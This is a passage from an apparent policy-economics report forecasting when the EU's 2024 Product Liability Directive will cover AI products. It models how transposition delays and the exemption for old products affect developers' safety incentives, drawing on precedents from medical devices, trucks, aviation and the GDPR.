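C = (t / L) × (ΣNP / 450.2)

- C is the coverage, meaning the share of people using one type of AI product who could rely on the new rules if it harmed them.
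- t is the number of months since 9 December 2026.
- L is the replacement time for that type of product, in months. If t is larger than L, the fraction t / L counts as 1.
- N is the population of a group of countries, in millions.
- P is the chance that a country in that group has its law in force at t.
- Σ means that N times P is added up over the five groups.

In the central scenario, twelve months have passed by December 2027 and the replacement time for hosted models is 30 months, so t / L is 0.4. The weighted population is 99.9 × 1 + 23.4 × 1 + 152.7 × 0.7 + 56.5 × 0.3 + 117.7 × 0.2 = 270.7 million people. Dividing this by the total population of 450.2 million gives 0.60, and multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.24.

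A year after the deadline, the new rules would cover about 24 of every 100 users of hosted AI in the EU. The other 76 would live in a country without a new law, use an old product, or both. The formula assumes that people use AI at the same rate in every country and that late laws cover products from the EU cut-off date onward, as Austria's draft would.

The table repeats the calculation for each type of product. Each cell again gives the slow, central and fast results.

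| Coverage | June 2027 | Dec 2027 | Dec 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | 3% / 8% / 31% | 8% / 24% / 81% | 31% / 71% / 100% |
| Downloadable models | 2% / 5% / 10% | 5% / 15% / 27% | 19% / 45% / 67% |
| Long-lived devices | 1% / 2% / 4% | 3% / 6% / 12% | 10% / 18% / 29% |

### Which assumption moves the result most

For hosted models, the forecast depends more on the replacement time than on the chances of national laws. Varying only the chances of national laws puts coverage in December 2027 between 17% and 32%, while varying only the replacement time puts it between 12% and 60%. Most of the wider range arises because it is unsettled whether a developer's own update can turn an old chatbot into a new product.

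For medical devices, the spread of national laws and the replacement of old equipment affect the forecast about equally in the first year. After that, the equipment's ten-year life matters much more, because nearly every country will have a law but most of the pumps on the wards will still be old.

France affects the forecast more than any other country. If it had a law in force by December 2027, the central estimate of the population share would rise from 60% to 72%.

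The forecast also depends on the assumption that late laws apply retroactively, and this assumption matters more as time passes. If each late country instead covers only products launched after its own law takes effect, covered products start replacing older ones later in those countries. The central estimate of coverage for hosted models then falls from 24% to about 17% in December 2027 and from 71% to about 47% in December 2028. The wording of a single clause on dates could therefore hurt victims about as much as a year of delay.

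### From an injury to the Court of Justice

Coverage determines when courts can decide a claim under the rules. Nicolas expects the rules' practical effect to become clear only with the first court decisions, which have their own delays.

| Step | Early | Central | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the deadline to an injury that leads to a lawsuit | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| From the injury to the lawsuit | 4 | 12 | 24 |
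| From the lawsuit to a trial judgment | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| From the trial judgment to an appeal judgment | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| From a national court's question to a Court of Justice ruling | 18 | 24 | 36, including a further national appeal |

These too are guesses, based on only a few past cases. The early column is for a small claim, such as one for lost photographs, which a local court could decide quickly. The late column is closer to *Veedfald*, the Danish kidney case, in which nearly seven years passed between the operation and the regional court's judgment.

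The first trial judgment would come in December 2027 on the early estimate, December 2029 on the central one and December 2032 on the late one. The forecast is for the first of many possible judgments, so one fast court is enough. But most claims may settle, and countries need not publish trial judgments. The first ruling will most likely be German, since Germany has about five-sixths of the population of the countries with a law ready at the deadline.

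A trial judge can ask the Court of Justice a question without waiting for an appeal. In the early scenario, the trial judge does this in December 2027 instead of deciding the case, and the Court answers in June 2029. In the central scenario, an appeal court asks in June 2031, when the first appeal judgments appear, and the Court answers in June 2033. That is 78 months after the deadline, compared with 66 months for the truck cartel ruling and 106 for the British product liability case.

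The first ruling may do little to clarify AI liability. Stibbe's *European Court of Justice sets aside Portuguese rules time-barring a damages action* describes a claim that Cogeco brought in 2015 against the broadcaster Sport TV. A Lisbon court asked how the Damages Directive applied, and the Court of Justice answered that it did not apply to the case. The Court could easily give the same answer about an AI product whose launch date is disputed. A ruling on how safe a chatbot has to be would then take longer.

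### The forecast dates

Dates that fall between the months listed in the earlier tables assume steady progress from one listed month to the next. For the last country to finish, the early date is based on the cartel directive and the central date on Poland's 1,013-day delay with the whistleblower directive. The late date assumes that every country except Spain finishes by December 2029 and that Spain takes another year. Long waits for a last country are common. The European Commission found that 51 of the 1,022 Single Market directives due by November 2025 still lacked a complete law in at least one member state.

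| Milestone | Early | Central | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First countries can apply the rules | 9 December 2026 | 9 December 2026 | 9 December 2026 |
| Half of the EU's people have a new law | March 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| All 27 countries have a new law | June 2028 | September 2029 | December 2030 |
| New rules cover half of hosted AI use | August 2027 | July 2028 | October 2029 |
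| New rules cover half of downloadable AI use | June 2028 | February 2029 | December 2030 |
| New rules cover half of long-lived AI devices | June 2030 | December 2031 | June 2034 |
| First trial judgment | December 2027 | December 2029 | December 2032 |
| First appeal judgment | December 2028 | June 2031 | December 2034 |
| First Court of Justice ruling | June 2029 | June 2033 | December 2037 |

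The early and late columns show plausible extremes, but the actual dates could fall outside them. The steps are unlikely to all go fast or all go slowly, so the real sequence will probably mix dates from different columns.

The exemption for old products delays coverage of hosted AI more than late national laws do. Even if every country had its law in force today, the rules would not cover half of hosted AI use until March 2028. Without the exemption, they would reach that share in August 2027, even if every country were as late as in the central forecast.

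### Published expectations and an early test

Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast to compare with these dates, and I know of no prediction market with a question on the directive. The closest comparison is from Rossi and Morales, who consider delay realistic in France and Spain. Their view fits the central scenario but gives no dates. In August Reed Smith expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt their laws in the autumn, and Germany did. Januschewsky considers it open whether Austria's draft can still take effect on 9 December, which seems optimistic because parliament has no bill to vote on.

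The Commission will probably send its first letters between mid-January and early March 2027, allowing an early check of the forecast. If six countries have complete laws at the deadline, 21 will get letters. The slow scenario implies 23 letters and the fast one 18. A few extra letters would not disprove the forecast, because countries with incomplete laws get them too. If the Commission sent only 14, as it did for the directive on abusive lawsuits, the forecast would be too pessimistic, and the chances for countries with drafts should move towards the fast column.

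### Whether Germany binds everyone, and whether four directives are enough

National delays may hardly matter to developers, who might not build one chatbot for Germany and another for Spain. If they make the fixes German law requires for everyone, the rules would affect them sooner than the dates above suggest. Setting the population part of the formula to 1 represents this case. Coverage of hosted models in December 2027 then rises from 24% to 40%, and it passes half in March 2028, four months sooner than in the central forecast.

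Even if developers treat the whole Union like Germany, the exemption for old products delays the rules' effect by more than a year. Their doing so would also change only how safe the products are, so a Spanish user harmed by a new chatbot in 2027 still has to sue under Spain's old rules.

Four directives are also a thin basis for a forecast. Their 108 country results are not independent, because one badly drafted directive slows down every country at once. Larger samples exist but mix in technical rules. *Transposition deficit* covers transport directives in nine countries, where about half of the national measures were on time and another 15% came within six months. The central forecast of 11 countries out of 27 by June 2027 is slower than that.

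Counts in Cullen International's *Transposition status of key EU environmental directives* (2026) fall on both sides of the central forecast. Ten countries seemed to have finished transposing the consumer empowerment directive within about three months, but only six had done so for the energy efficiency directive after eight months.

Countries implemented the 1985 Directive more slowly than the slow scenario assumes. Two years after its deadline, only half of the twelve countries had a law in force, compared with 22 of 27 in the scenario. I gave this precedent less weight because strict liability was new to most of those countries, but anyone who expects the new disclosure rules to meet the same resistance would have reason to lower the chances for December 2028. If half of the population were covered by then, coverage of hosted models would be 40% instead of 71%.

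## Economic theory of how delay and exempt products change developers' incentives

The forecast estimates how much AI use the new rules will cover. The safety gain from that coverage depends on how developers respond, and economists have a standard model of how firms respond to liability.

### How much a firm spends on care

Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) models how liability affects a firm's spending on care. The firm spends x on care, which for AI includes testing and monitoring. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less with each extra euro. If an accident causes harm h, the expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the firm pays for both care and harm, so it minimises the same sum. It keeps spending on care until the last euro saves one euro of expected harm, or −p′(x)h = 1.

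In this simple version, fault-based liability leads firms to take as much care as strict liability does, because a firm that takes exactly the care the court requires owes nothing. The two rules differ in how much risky activity takes place, a result that goes back to *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980). Under fault-based liability, a careful firm's price leaves out the cost of the remaining harm, so customers buy too much of a dangerous product. Strict liability puts that cost into the price. It also gives firms a reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe. For example, a judge can check whether a developer kept activity logs but can hardly tell how hard its testers tried to break the model.

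Customers can also push firms to make safer products. A hospital that can judge the risk of an infusion pump will pay less for a dangerous one, and in Shavell's model liability is unnecessary when buyers are perfectly informed. But Ana cannot judge the risk of her insulin app. If users know only the average risk of such apps, a developer gains nothing by being safer than average, so in the model it spends nothing on care unless the law makes it pay for harm. Delay should therefore matter most for consumer apps and for harm to people who are not customers.

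### What delay does to care

Firms rarely expect to pay for all the harm they cause, because some victims never sue and others cannot prove their case. Let s be the share the firm expects to pay. The firm then minimises x + s·p(x)h, so it stops spending when the last euro prevents 1/s euros of harm. If s is 0.5, the developer will turn down a test that costs €100,000 and prevents €180,000 of harm, because the test saves it only €90,000.

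The new rules should raise s, since they help claimants with evidence and proof. Suppose the firm expects to pay a share o under the old rules and a larger share n under the new ones, and that the new rules cover a fraction q of the harm its products cause. Then

s = o + q(n − o)

A late national law lowers q, and so does the exemption for older products. The firm spends less as a result.

In an invented example, a developer's products would cause €20 million of harm a year without precautions, and each €1 million it spends on precautions cuts the remaining harm by 63%. Spending x million euros therefore leaves 20·e^(−x) million euros of harm. The developer expects to pay a share s of that harm, which is 20% under the old rules and 50% under the new ones. Its best spending is ln(20s) million euros, which leaves 1/s million euros of harm. The values of q in the third and fourth rows are the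 central forecasts for hosted models.

| Situation | q | s | Care per year | Remaining harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for all harm | – | 1 | €3.0m | €1.0m |
| New rules cover everything | 1 | 0.50 | €2.3m | €2.0m |
| Coverage in December 2028 | 0.71 | 0.41 | €2.1m | €2.4m |
| Coverage in December 2027 | 0.24 | 0.27 | €1.7m | €3.7m |
| Old rules only | 0 | 0.20 | €1.4m | €5.0m |

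The direction of the effect is general, but its size depends on how harm falls as spending rises. Here, halving s doubles the harm. If harm were inversely proportional to spending, halving s would raise it by only 41%.

Delay also weakens developers' incentives to monitor and support a product more than their incentives to design it carefully. A developer that designs a product in December 2026 for four years of use pays for the design once, so it considers all four years. On the central forecast of national laws, about 78% of that use will take place in countries whose new law is in force, compared with only 43% of use in the first year. The developer can cut monitoring and support in that first year and restore them later.

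In theory, courts could correct for victims who go uncompensated by raising the damages awarded to others. Shavell shows that if a firm pays damages only with probability q, multiplying them by 1/q restores the right incentive. The 2024 Directive provides for compensation but contains no such multiplier.

### Why sparing old products keeps them in use

Economists worked out the effects of exempting old products mostly by studying pollution rules. In 1982 Howard Gruenspecht analysed American emission standards that applied only to new cars. The standards made new cars more expensive, so drivers kept their old, dirtier ones for longer, which economists now call the Gruenspecht effect. Under some conditions, total pollution can end up higher than with no new standard.

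Lawmakers still have reasons to exempt old products from new rules. Building a safeguard into a new factory usually costs less than adding it to an old one, changing the rules after someone has invested seems unfair, and existing owners lobby harder than future ones. The cost argument applies well to an infusion pump but poorly to a hosted chatbot, which the developer can change for every user overnight.

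In the example, a developer spends €1.4 million on care under the old rules and €2.3 million under the new ones. It pays victims €1 million either way, because under the new rules it pays a higher share of less harm. The exemption therefore saves the developer about €0.9 million a year, all of it on care, but leaves victims with €4 million of uncompensated harm instead of €1 million.

A developer can try to secure that saving by releasing early. For example, it can release a product due in January 2027 in the first week of December 2026, with a month less testing. This makes the product more dangerous, but the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of the extra harm. The same incentive will return before December 2027 and August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply. It will be stronger then because one early sale can exempt later units of the same type from those rules.

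The developer can also keep the old version on sale for longer, replacing it only if the new one would add more than €0.9 million a year to its profit. Customers also have a reason to choose the old version, because the new version's price includes more of the expected harm. Those who underestimate the risk will see only that the old version is cheaper.

Finally, the developer can avoid changes that would make the product legally new. A pure safety fix probably wouldn't end the exemption, because it creates no new or greater hazard. The difficult cases are changes that lower the overall risk but add a new hazard, such as an update that makes a model more reliable but also lets it delete files.

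The exemption can even leave people worse off than if the EU had changed nothing. Suppose a newer model makes precautions 40% cheaper, and moving customers to it costs the developer €0.3 million a year. If the old rules covered both models, switching would save the developer €0.65 million a year on care and compensation. The developer would switch, and yearly harm would fall from €5 million to €3 million. If the new rules apply to the newer model, switching saves only €0.1 million, which is less than the cost of moving customers. The developer therefore keeps the old model, and yearly harm stays at €5 million.

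Developers of leading chatbots are unlikely to stay with a 2026 model to reduce their liability, because they would lose far more in sales than they would save. This is more plausible for specialised software that has few competitors and whose customers dislike change.

### A hosted model and an infusion pump over ten years

The exemption matters more when old products stay in use longer. Suppose every country has its new law from the first day, so only the exemption reduces coverage. The developer of a hosted model moves all its users to a new product over twelve months. The maker of an infusion pump keeps selling pumps for the whole decade, and hospitals take ten years to replace their stock. Each company has the same costs and harm as in the earlier example. Its old and new products share most of their software, so it takes the same care over both.

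If replacement is steady over L years, as the forecast assumes, yearly harm after t years is 1/(0.2 + 0.3t/L) million euros. This averages (1/0.3) × ln(0.5/0.2), or €3.05 million a year, over the replacement period, compared with €2 million without the exemption. Each year of replacement time therefore adds about €1.05 million of harm.

| Product | Harm over ten years | Added by the exemption |
|---|---|---|
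| Any product, with no exemption | €20.0m | – |
| Hosted model, replaced within one year | €21.1m | €1.1m (5%) |
| Hosted model, replaced over five years | €25.3m | €5.3m (26%) |
| Infusion pump, replaced over ten years | €30.5m | €10.5m (53%) |
| Infusion pump, if the exemption covered every unit of the type | €50.0m | €30.0m (150%) |

The first hosted model gains little from its exemption because the exemption ends before it is worth much. If courts treat only separately launched services as new, the five-year row is more accurate.

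The exemption covers half of all pump use over the decade. In the last row, the AI Act's exemption by type and model is applied to liability, so a manufacturer that never changed its design would stay exempt for all ten years of sales.

The assumption that the pump maker takes equal care with old and new pumps may be too favorable to it. If it can monitor and patch the new pumps more thoroughly than the old ones, and the cost of care rises with the number of pumps, total harm reaches €35 million, of which patients with older pumps suffer €25 million.

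### One version for 27 countries

Staggered national laws matter less if a developer sells a single version everywhere. The strictest large market then sets the standard for safety requirements, but it may not do so for liability. If a product without activity logs is illegal in Germany, the developer has to add logs for everyone or leave Germany. Under liability rules, it can also leave the product as it is and pay the German victims.

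Suppose a precaution would prevent €1 million of harm across the EU. A developer will pay up to €200,000 for it under the old rules, and up to €500,000 once all 27 countries have new laws. If only the four countries that are ready, with 22% of the EU's population, have new laws, the limit is about €267,000. The developer will therefore take a precaution costing €250,000, and German law will help protect users in Spain. A precaution costing €400,000 will have to wait until more countries pass new laws. The forecast's optimistic case, in which developers treat the whole EU like Germany, is rational only for cheaper precautions.

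A judgment could strengthen the German effect, because once a German court has found a particular defect, the developer can expect to lose every further German case over it. If the developer expects to pay for all the German harm and a fifth of the remaining harm, it will spend up to about €350,000 on the fix.

A developer could avoid most of this by offering separate versions in countries with and without a new law. In the example, however, splitting a service this way would cut its yearly costs by only about €84,000, probably less than the cost of maintaining a second version.

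Switching off a single feature is much cheaper. Suppose a function that lets a chatbot operate the user's computer earns €1 per user a year and causes €2.40 of harm. The developer expects to pay €1.20 of that in Germany and €0.48 in Spain, so it withholds the function from Germans and offers it to Spaniards without making it any safer. German users avoid the harm but lose the function, and Spanish users get no protection from German law. The law of the victim's home country usually applies, so the developer has to go by where customers live, not where they log in. Developers can't switch off features by country in model weights that people have already downloaded, so they are more likely to release a single version of those.

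### Capability growth during the lag

AI systems will change a good deal before the rules cover most of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's success from that time.

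*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which is that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) described a slower trend of one doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The number of doublings in a lag is the lag's length divided by the doubling time. The table uses the central forecast dates.

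| Period | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in task length | Doublings at 7 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline until half the EU's people have a new law | 8 | 2.2 | 5 times | 1.1 | 2 times |
| Deadline until the rules cover half of hosted AI use | 19 | 5.3 | 39 times | 2.7 | 7 times |
| A period as long as parliaments had for transposition | 24 | 6.7 | 102 times | 3.4 | 11 times |
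| Deadline until the first trial judgment | 36 | 10.0 | 1,024 times | 5.1 | 35 times |

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers took, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This check doesn't show whether the trend will continue, and the last row in particular assumes three more years at the present pace.

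Equal multiples of task length may not be equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

Growth in AI capabilities also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI lags on work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI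 and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

Software inside devices may improve more slowly still. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubles about 0.6 times a year. At that rate, a time horizon would double six times over a pump's ten-year life, compared with 33 times at the rate for software tasks.

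### Why task length does not measure harm

Harm depends on what an AI system controls, how many people use it and whether anyone checks its work, so a longer time horizon does not mean proportionally more harm. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said it was unclear how growing capabilities correspond to real-world impact. Choosing an insulin dose takes a nurse a minute and a wrong dose can kill, while a bad report that took a model a week to write may do no damage. A more capable model may also make fewer mistakes on any given task, though people are likely to trust it with more important tasks and to watch it less.

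In the care model, greater danger alone does not widen the gap in harm between the old and new rules. If the harm without precautions rises from €20 million to €40 million, the developer spends another €0.7 million on care under either regime, and the remaining harm stays the same. The gap grows if precautions become more expensive, for instance because nobody knows how to test an agent that works alone for days. It also grows with the number of users, because more users raise both the harm and the cost of preventing it. If both double, so does the harm that a year's delay adds. If there are more users in 2028 than in 2027, late transposition would therefore add more harm in 2028.

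Fast progress also makes the exemption less attractive for hosted models, where it was already worth little. The length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so a year-old model handles tasks a tenth as long as the newest one does, and most customers will want to switch whatever the liability rules are. The exemption loses less of its appeal for products such as hospital pumps, because hospitals do not replace a working pump just because a better one has come out.

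### Arguments for waiting

The best argument for delay is that it gives people time to learn. In 2026 nobody knows much about which precautions work for AI agents, and developers that had to guess might spend heavily on the wrong ones. Courts lack the same knowledge when they decide how much safety the public may expect. Staggered adoption also helps, because other countries can watch how German judges use the presumptions before their own acts take effect.

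In the care model's example, care and harm together cost society €6.4 million a year under the old rules and €4.3 million under the new ones. A year of delay therefore costs €2.1 million, and it is worthwhile only if what people learn in that year later saves more than that. Delay may also slow learning, because victims' lawsuits and the new disclosure rules would help reveal what went wrong. Parliaments that act late are also not usually waiting for evidence.

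The other main objection is that early liability may discourage useful products. In the simple model strict liability never does this, because the developer of a product worth more than its full cost can charge a price that covers that cost. The result fails if much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay. Suppose Ana's insulin app saves health insurers €10 million a year in hospital costs, and its developer earns €3 million before safety and compensation costs, which are €2.4 million under the old rules and €3.3 million under the new ones. The developer would withdraw the app under the new rules, even though it does far more good than harm.

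Liability can also be too heavy. Shavell notes that a firm liable for harm it did not cause may take excessive care or give up a useful activity. The 2024 Directive's presumptions create that risk. If a faulty sensor caused an overdose but the developer cannot prove it, the developer pays for someone else's defect. Liability would be too heavy overall only if these mistakes outweighed the harm for which nobody claims compensation. Because there were so few product liability disputes under the old rules, underpayment looks like the larger problem for now.

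The effect on small firms could go either way. A start-up that cannot get insurance may drop a product that a large company would sell. But a start-up with €1 million in assets can lose no more than that, even if its product causes €50 million of harm, so it may take too little care. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Making liability stricter or bringing the new rules into force sooner does little to solve it.

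## Observed behaviour of firms facing a rule with a known start date

In theory, developers will launch early, keep old versions on sale and avoid changes that would end their exemption. Researchers have measured some of the ways firms in other industries responded to rules that start on a known date and exempt older products. European medical device makers are the closest comparison.

### Medical devices with old certificates

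The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, raised the standard of evidence makers need to sell medical devices, including software. Devices certified before that date, known as legacy devices, can stay on sale under the older directives for a transition period. This exemption covers newly made units of an old type, so it is closer to the AI Act's exemption than to the one in the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which depends on when each unit goes on the market.

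A legacy device loses its status if the maker significantly changes its design or purpose. Under *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), from MDCG, the group of national device authorities, a maker may narrow a device's purpose or carry out a safety correction that the authorities have accepted without losing that status. Adding a new illness or group of patients, or opening a professional device to lay users, is a significant change. The maker can ask its notified body, the organisation that certifies the device, to confirm in writing that a change is not significant. AI developers have no similar body to ask whether an update is a substantial modification under the 2024 Directive.

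A significant change to a legacy device requires a new certificate, which is slow and expensive to get. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), funded by the European Commission, surveyed 152 manufacturers. Their median cost for a first product certificate was €100,000, and 54% of those who answered said certification took at least 19 months. MPO, a trade magazine, advised manufacturers not to change designs until they had the new certificate, and warned that legacy devices could get stuck in their current configuration.

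Many makers probably followed such advice, but there seems to be no count of the improvements they held back. *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* (Svempe, 2026) lists constraints on software updates among the obstacles for medical software but gives no figure. The claim that the exemption froze designs therefore rests on a strong incentive and professional advice.

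The evidence is better that makers stayed under the old rules for a long time. By the end of October 2025, the 152 makers in the Austrian survey had put 134,018 devices on the market under the old directives, counting each catalogue number as one device. Their new certificates covered 49,671 devices, and only 3,121 of these had never been on the EU market before. The survey has run three times:

| | October 2023 | October 2024 | October 2025 |
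|---|---|---|---|
| Device makers surveyed | 501 | 161 | 152 |
| Had moved at most a tenth of their range to the new rules | 57% | 50% | 38% |
| Had moved more than 90% | 22% | 22% | 35% |
| Had signed an agreement with a notified body | 67% | 90% | 90% |

The jump in signed agreements seems to be a deadline effect, because makers had to sign by 26 September 2024, a month before the second survey's reference date, to keep legacy status. Some of the rise may also come from differences between the survey samples. Even so, eight years after the EU adopted the regulation, more than a third of makers had moved a tenth or less of their product range to it.

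The delay was only partly the makers' choice. Few notified bodies existed when the regulation took effect, and applications built up. In a proposal to revise the rules, the European Commission attributed the longer transition to this bottleneck, the stricter requirements and makers' insufficient preparation. The regulation had already started to apply a year late because of the pandemic. The old certificates were originally due to expire by May 2024, but makers now have until December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for others. The EU also extended the transition for diagnostic tests twice. The European Commission (2025) called the repeated extensions "only a short-term solution", and an EU presentation to the IMDRF (2026), a forum of device regulators, also referred to temporary relief.

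Medical device makers that certified early paid to meet a deadline that the EU then postponed, while those that waited gained several years. The late postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules may have taught AI developers the same lesson. The 2024 Product Liability Directive is less open to this kind of pressure because liability does not depend on certification, so a certification backlog cannot force the EU to move the date.

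### Products that device makers dropped or took elsewhere

Nearly half of the makers in the Austrian survey (73 of 152) had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021. The most common reason, given by 46 of the 73, was directly related to the regulation, as they said a product's revenue did not justify the cost of approving it again. Low sales were mentioned by 37, and recalls or safety concerns by only one. Makers could give several reasons, and those with complaints may have been more willing to answer.

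Svempe's survey is the most relevant to AI because it covers software, but only 35 of the 691 makers invited in spring 2025 replied, or about 5%. Six of the 26 that had planned a new product had cancelled a launch because of the regulation, and eight of the 23 with more than one product had dropped at least one. Six were withdrawing at least one product from the EU market while still selling it elsewhere. With so few replies, the survey shows that such cases exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

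Sixteen of the 35 saw no point in certification if the buyers are individual consumers. Svempe suspects that makers of low-risk tools sell them as "wellness" products to stay outside the device rules. The 2024 Directive would still apply, since a wellness app is as much a product as a medical one, but a claimant could not rely on the medical device rules to have a defect presumed.

Trade associations report larger effects. In BVMed's *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025), a survey of 245 manufacturers mostly based in Germany, 53% said they had cut research projects because of the rules, and 40% no longer launched innovations in the EU. More than half of that 40% launched them elsewhere, most often in the United States. MedTech Europe (2025) also found fewer manufacturers choosing Europe for a first launch than under the old directives. Both organisations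 lobby for looser rules, and both surveys rely on companies' own judgement of the cause.

The Commission's evaluation, published by the Council of the EU, is more cautious. It says that nobody can yet credibly estimate how far the regulations alone have affected the supply of devices, because there is no reliable baseline and supply chains and demand also changed. Since January 2025, makers have had to warn the authorities if stopping the supply of a device could seriously harm patients. The evaluation counted about 40 warnings, which is few compared with the survey answers, but this count excludes devices that hospitals can easily replace.

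According to the evaluation, reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, but most devices in use were still legacy devices, so the figures could not show whether the new rules had made devices safer. Courts and researchers will have the same problem with early figures on AI injuries while most products in use are grandfathered.

The withdrawals are probably a poor guide to how AI firms will respond to liability rules. Device makers pay for a certificate whether or not anyone is ever hurt, and that fixed cost makes a product with few customers unprofitable. Liability for such a product costs little, because few people can be harmed. The reluctance to change old products is a better guide, especially for AI inside medical devices. An update that lets an old infusion pump set doses itself would probably end its legacy status and its exemption from the 2024 Directive.

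In BVMed's survey, 38% of makers kept some products out of certain EU countries because of national requirements such as languages and databases. Slovakia, Hungary, Croatia and Romania were the most affected. Developers could in principle skip Hungary and Croatia, which are also among the first countries with a new product liability law, but a liability law does not require a separate version or registration, and they would have to leave Germany as well to avoid the new rules.

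### Buying trucks before an emission standard

American emission standards for heavy trucks apply only to new engines, so a haulage company can avoid the extra cost by buying before the start date. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, modelled this choice and tested the model on sales data. They found that sales spiked just before new standards took effect and slumped afterwards.

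The 2007 US emissions standard for heavy truck engines is the best-known case. In *2007 Truck Market*, Smith and Lockridge (2007) cited analysts' estimate that customers had bought around 55,000 trucks early, and reported that dealers had stocked up on models with the old engines. According to FleetOwner's *Light/Medium Market*, sales of the heaviest trucks in the first ten months of 2006 were 12.6% higher than a year earlier, while sales of light vehicles fell by 6.6%. A general boom in vehicle sales is therefore an unlikely explanation, though freight companies may have had other reasons to expand that year.

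ERM (2022), a consultancy, disputes the pattern. It compared monthly sales and production of heavy trucks with those of cars and light trucks around the 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014 standards. Some effects were statistically significant, but the models generally did not support the claim of early buying, and employment in truck factories showed no sign of it. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022) noted that three environmental organisations had commissioned the study, and quoted an industry analyst who dismissed it as nonsense.

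Early truck buying before 2007 seems real, since evidence from dealers, buyers and sales figures supports it, but ERM's results cast doubt on whether every new standard causes a rush. The size of the price increase and the state of the freight market probably matter. Some fleets told Heavy Duty Trucking that they were already buying ahead of the 2027 standard.

Customers in the truck market gain from buying early, but with AI the developer keeps most of the saving and the customer's legal position gets worse, so any rush would have to come from sellers. A hospital that hurries a pump order to beat the cut-off pays no less unless the maker passes on the saving, and its patients lose the new protections.

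The dealers' stockpiles are a closer parallel. Supplying a distributor counts as placing a product on the market. A manufacturer could therefore ship home robots to independent wholesalers in the EU by 8 December 2026, and the old rules would still apply to any the wholesalers sold in mid-2027. Hosted software cannot be stockpiled in this way.

### Aircraft owners after the makers' liability ended

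In 1994, the US General Aviation Revitalization Act ended product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. For a replacement part, the 18 years run from its installation. The EU's 2024 Directive has no equally clear rule on when the period starts for a new component in an old product.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study how liability affects the people who use a product. This effect is hard to isolate because makers and users usually change their behaviour together. Here the makers had designed the aircraft decades earlier and could do little when one turned 18, but its owner immediately lost the right to sue them. If accidents changed at that age, the owners' behaviour was the likely cause.

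Helland and Tabarrok's working paper (2008) covers nearly all small American aircraft from 1982 to 2003, more than 210,000 of them. Because accidents are rare, they sampled 10,000 aircraft that had crashed at least once and 10,000 that had not, then reweighted the sample to match the real proportions. A rough comparison of aircraft over and under 18 years old, before and after the act, suggested that the risk of an accident had fallen by 38%, but they warned that this estimate had clear problems. The published estimate, which used better controls, was 13.6%, as Tabarrok explained in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

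Accidents fell when aircraft makers stopped being liable. Owners flew less, especially at night, and more of them filed flight plans and wore seat belts. The study's design supports a causal reading better than any of the medical device surveys, because the law applied to aircraft based on their age, not how safe they were.

The result for pilots does not show that exempting old AI products will make people safer. Pilots can prevent many accidents, they know how old their aircraft is, and a crash may kill them. Ana cannot see inside her insulin app and probably does not know its launch date, so she cannot make up for weaker rights by taking more care. The result might carry over to people who let an AI agent work on their files, since they can make backups or limit its access, but only if they know they have little chance of compensation.

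The study holds the makers' care constant, so it cannot show whether makers design less safe aircraft once they expect the liability to end. They do seem to have responded in other ways. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small aircraft because of liability, resumed soon after the act passed. Lawsuits against a typical maker fell from 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. But the economy was also growing during the revival, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from the act's. The EU's exemption is also much weaker than the act's, because makers of old AI products remain liable under the 1985 Directive.

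### Websites and the start of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, started to apply in every member state on 25 May 2018, two years after its adoption. It covered existing services as well as new ones, so it is a test case for how firms respond to a known start date when older products are not exempt.

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2019) tracked the 500 most popular websites in each EU country before and after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it close to the start date. The share with a cookie notice rose from 46% in January to 62% after the law began to apply. Although firms had two years to prepare, they did much of the visible work in the last few weeks.

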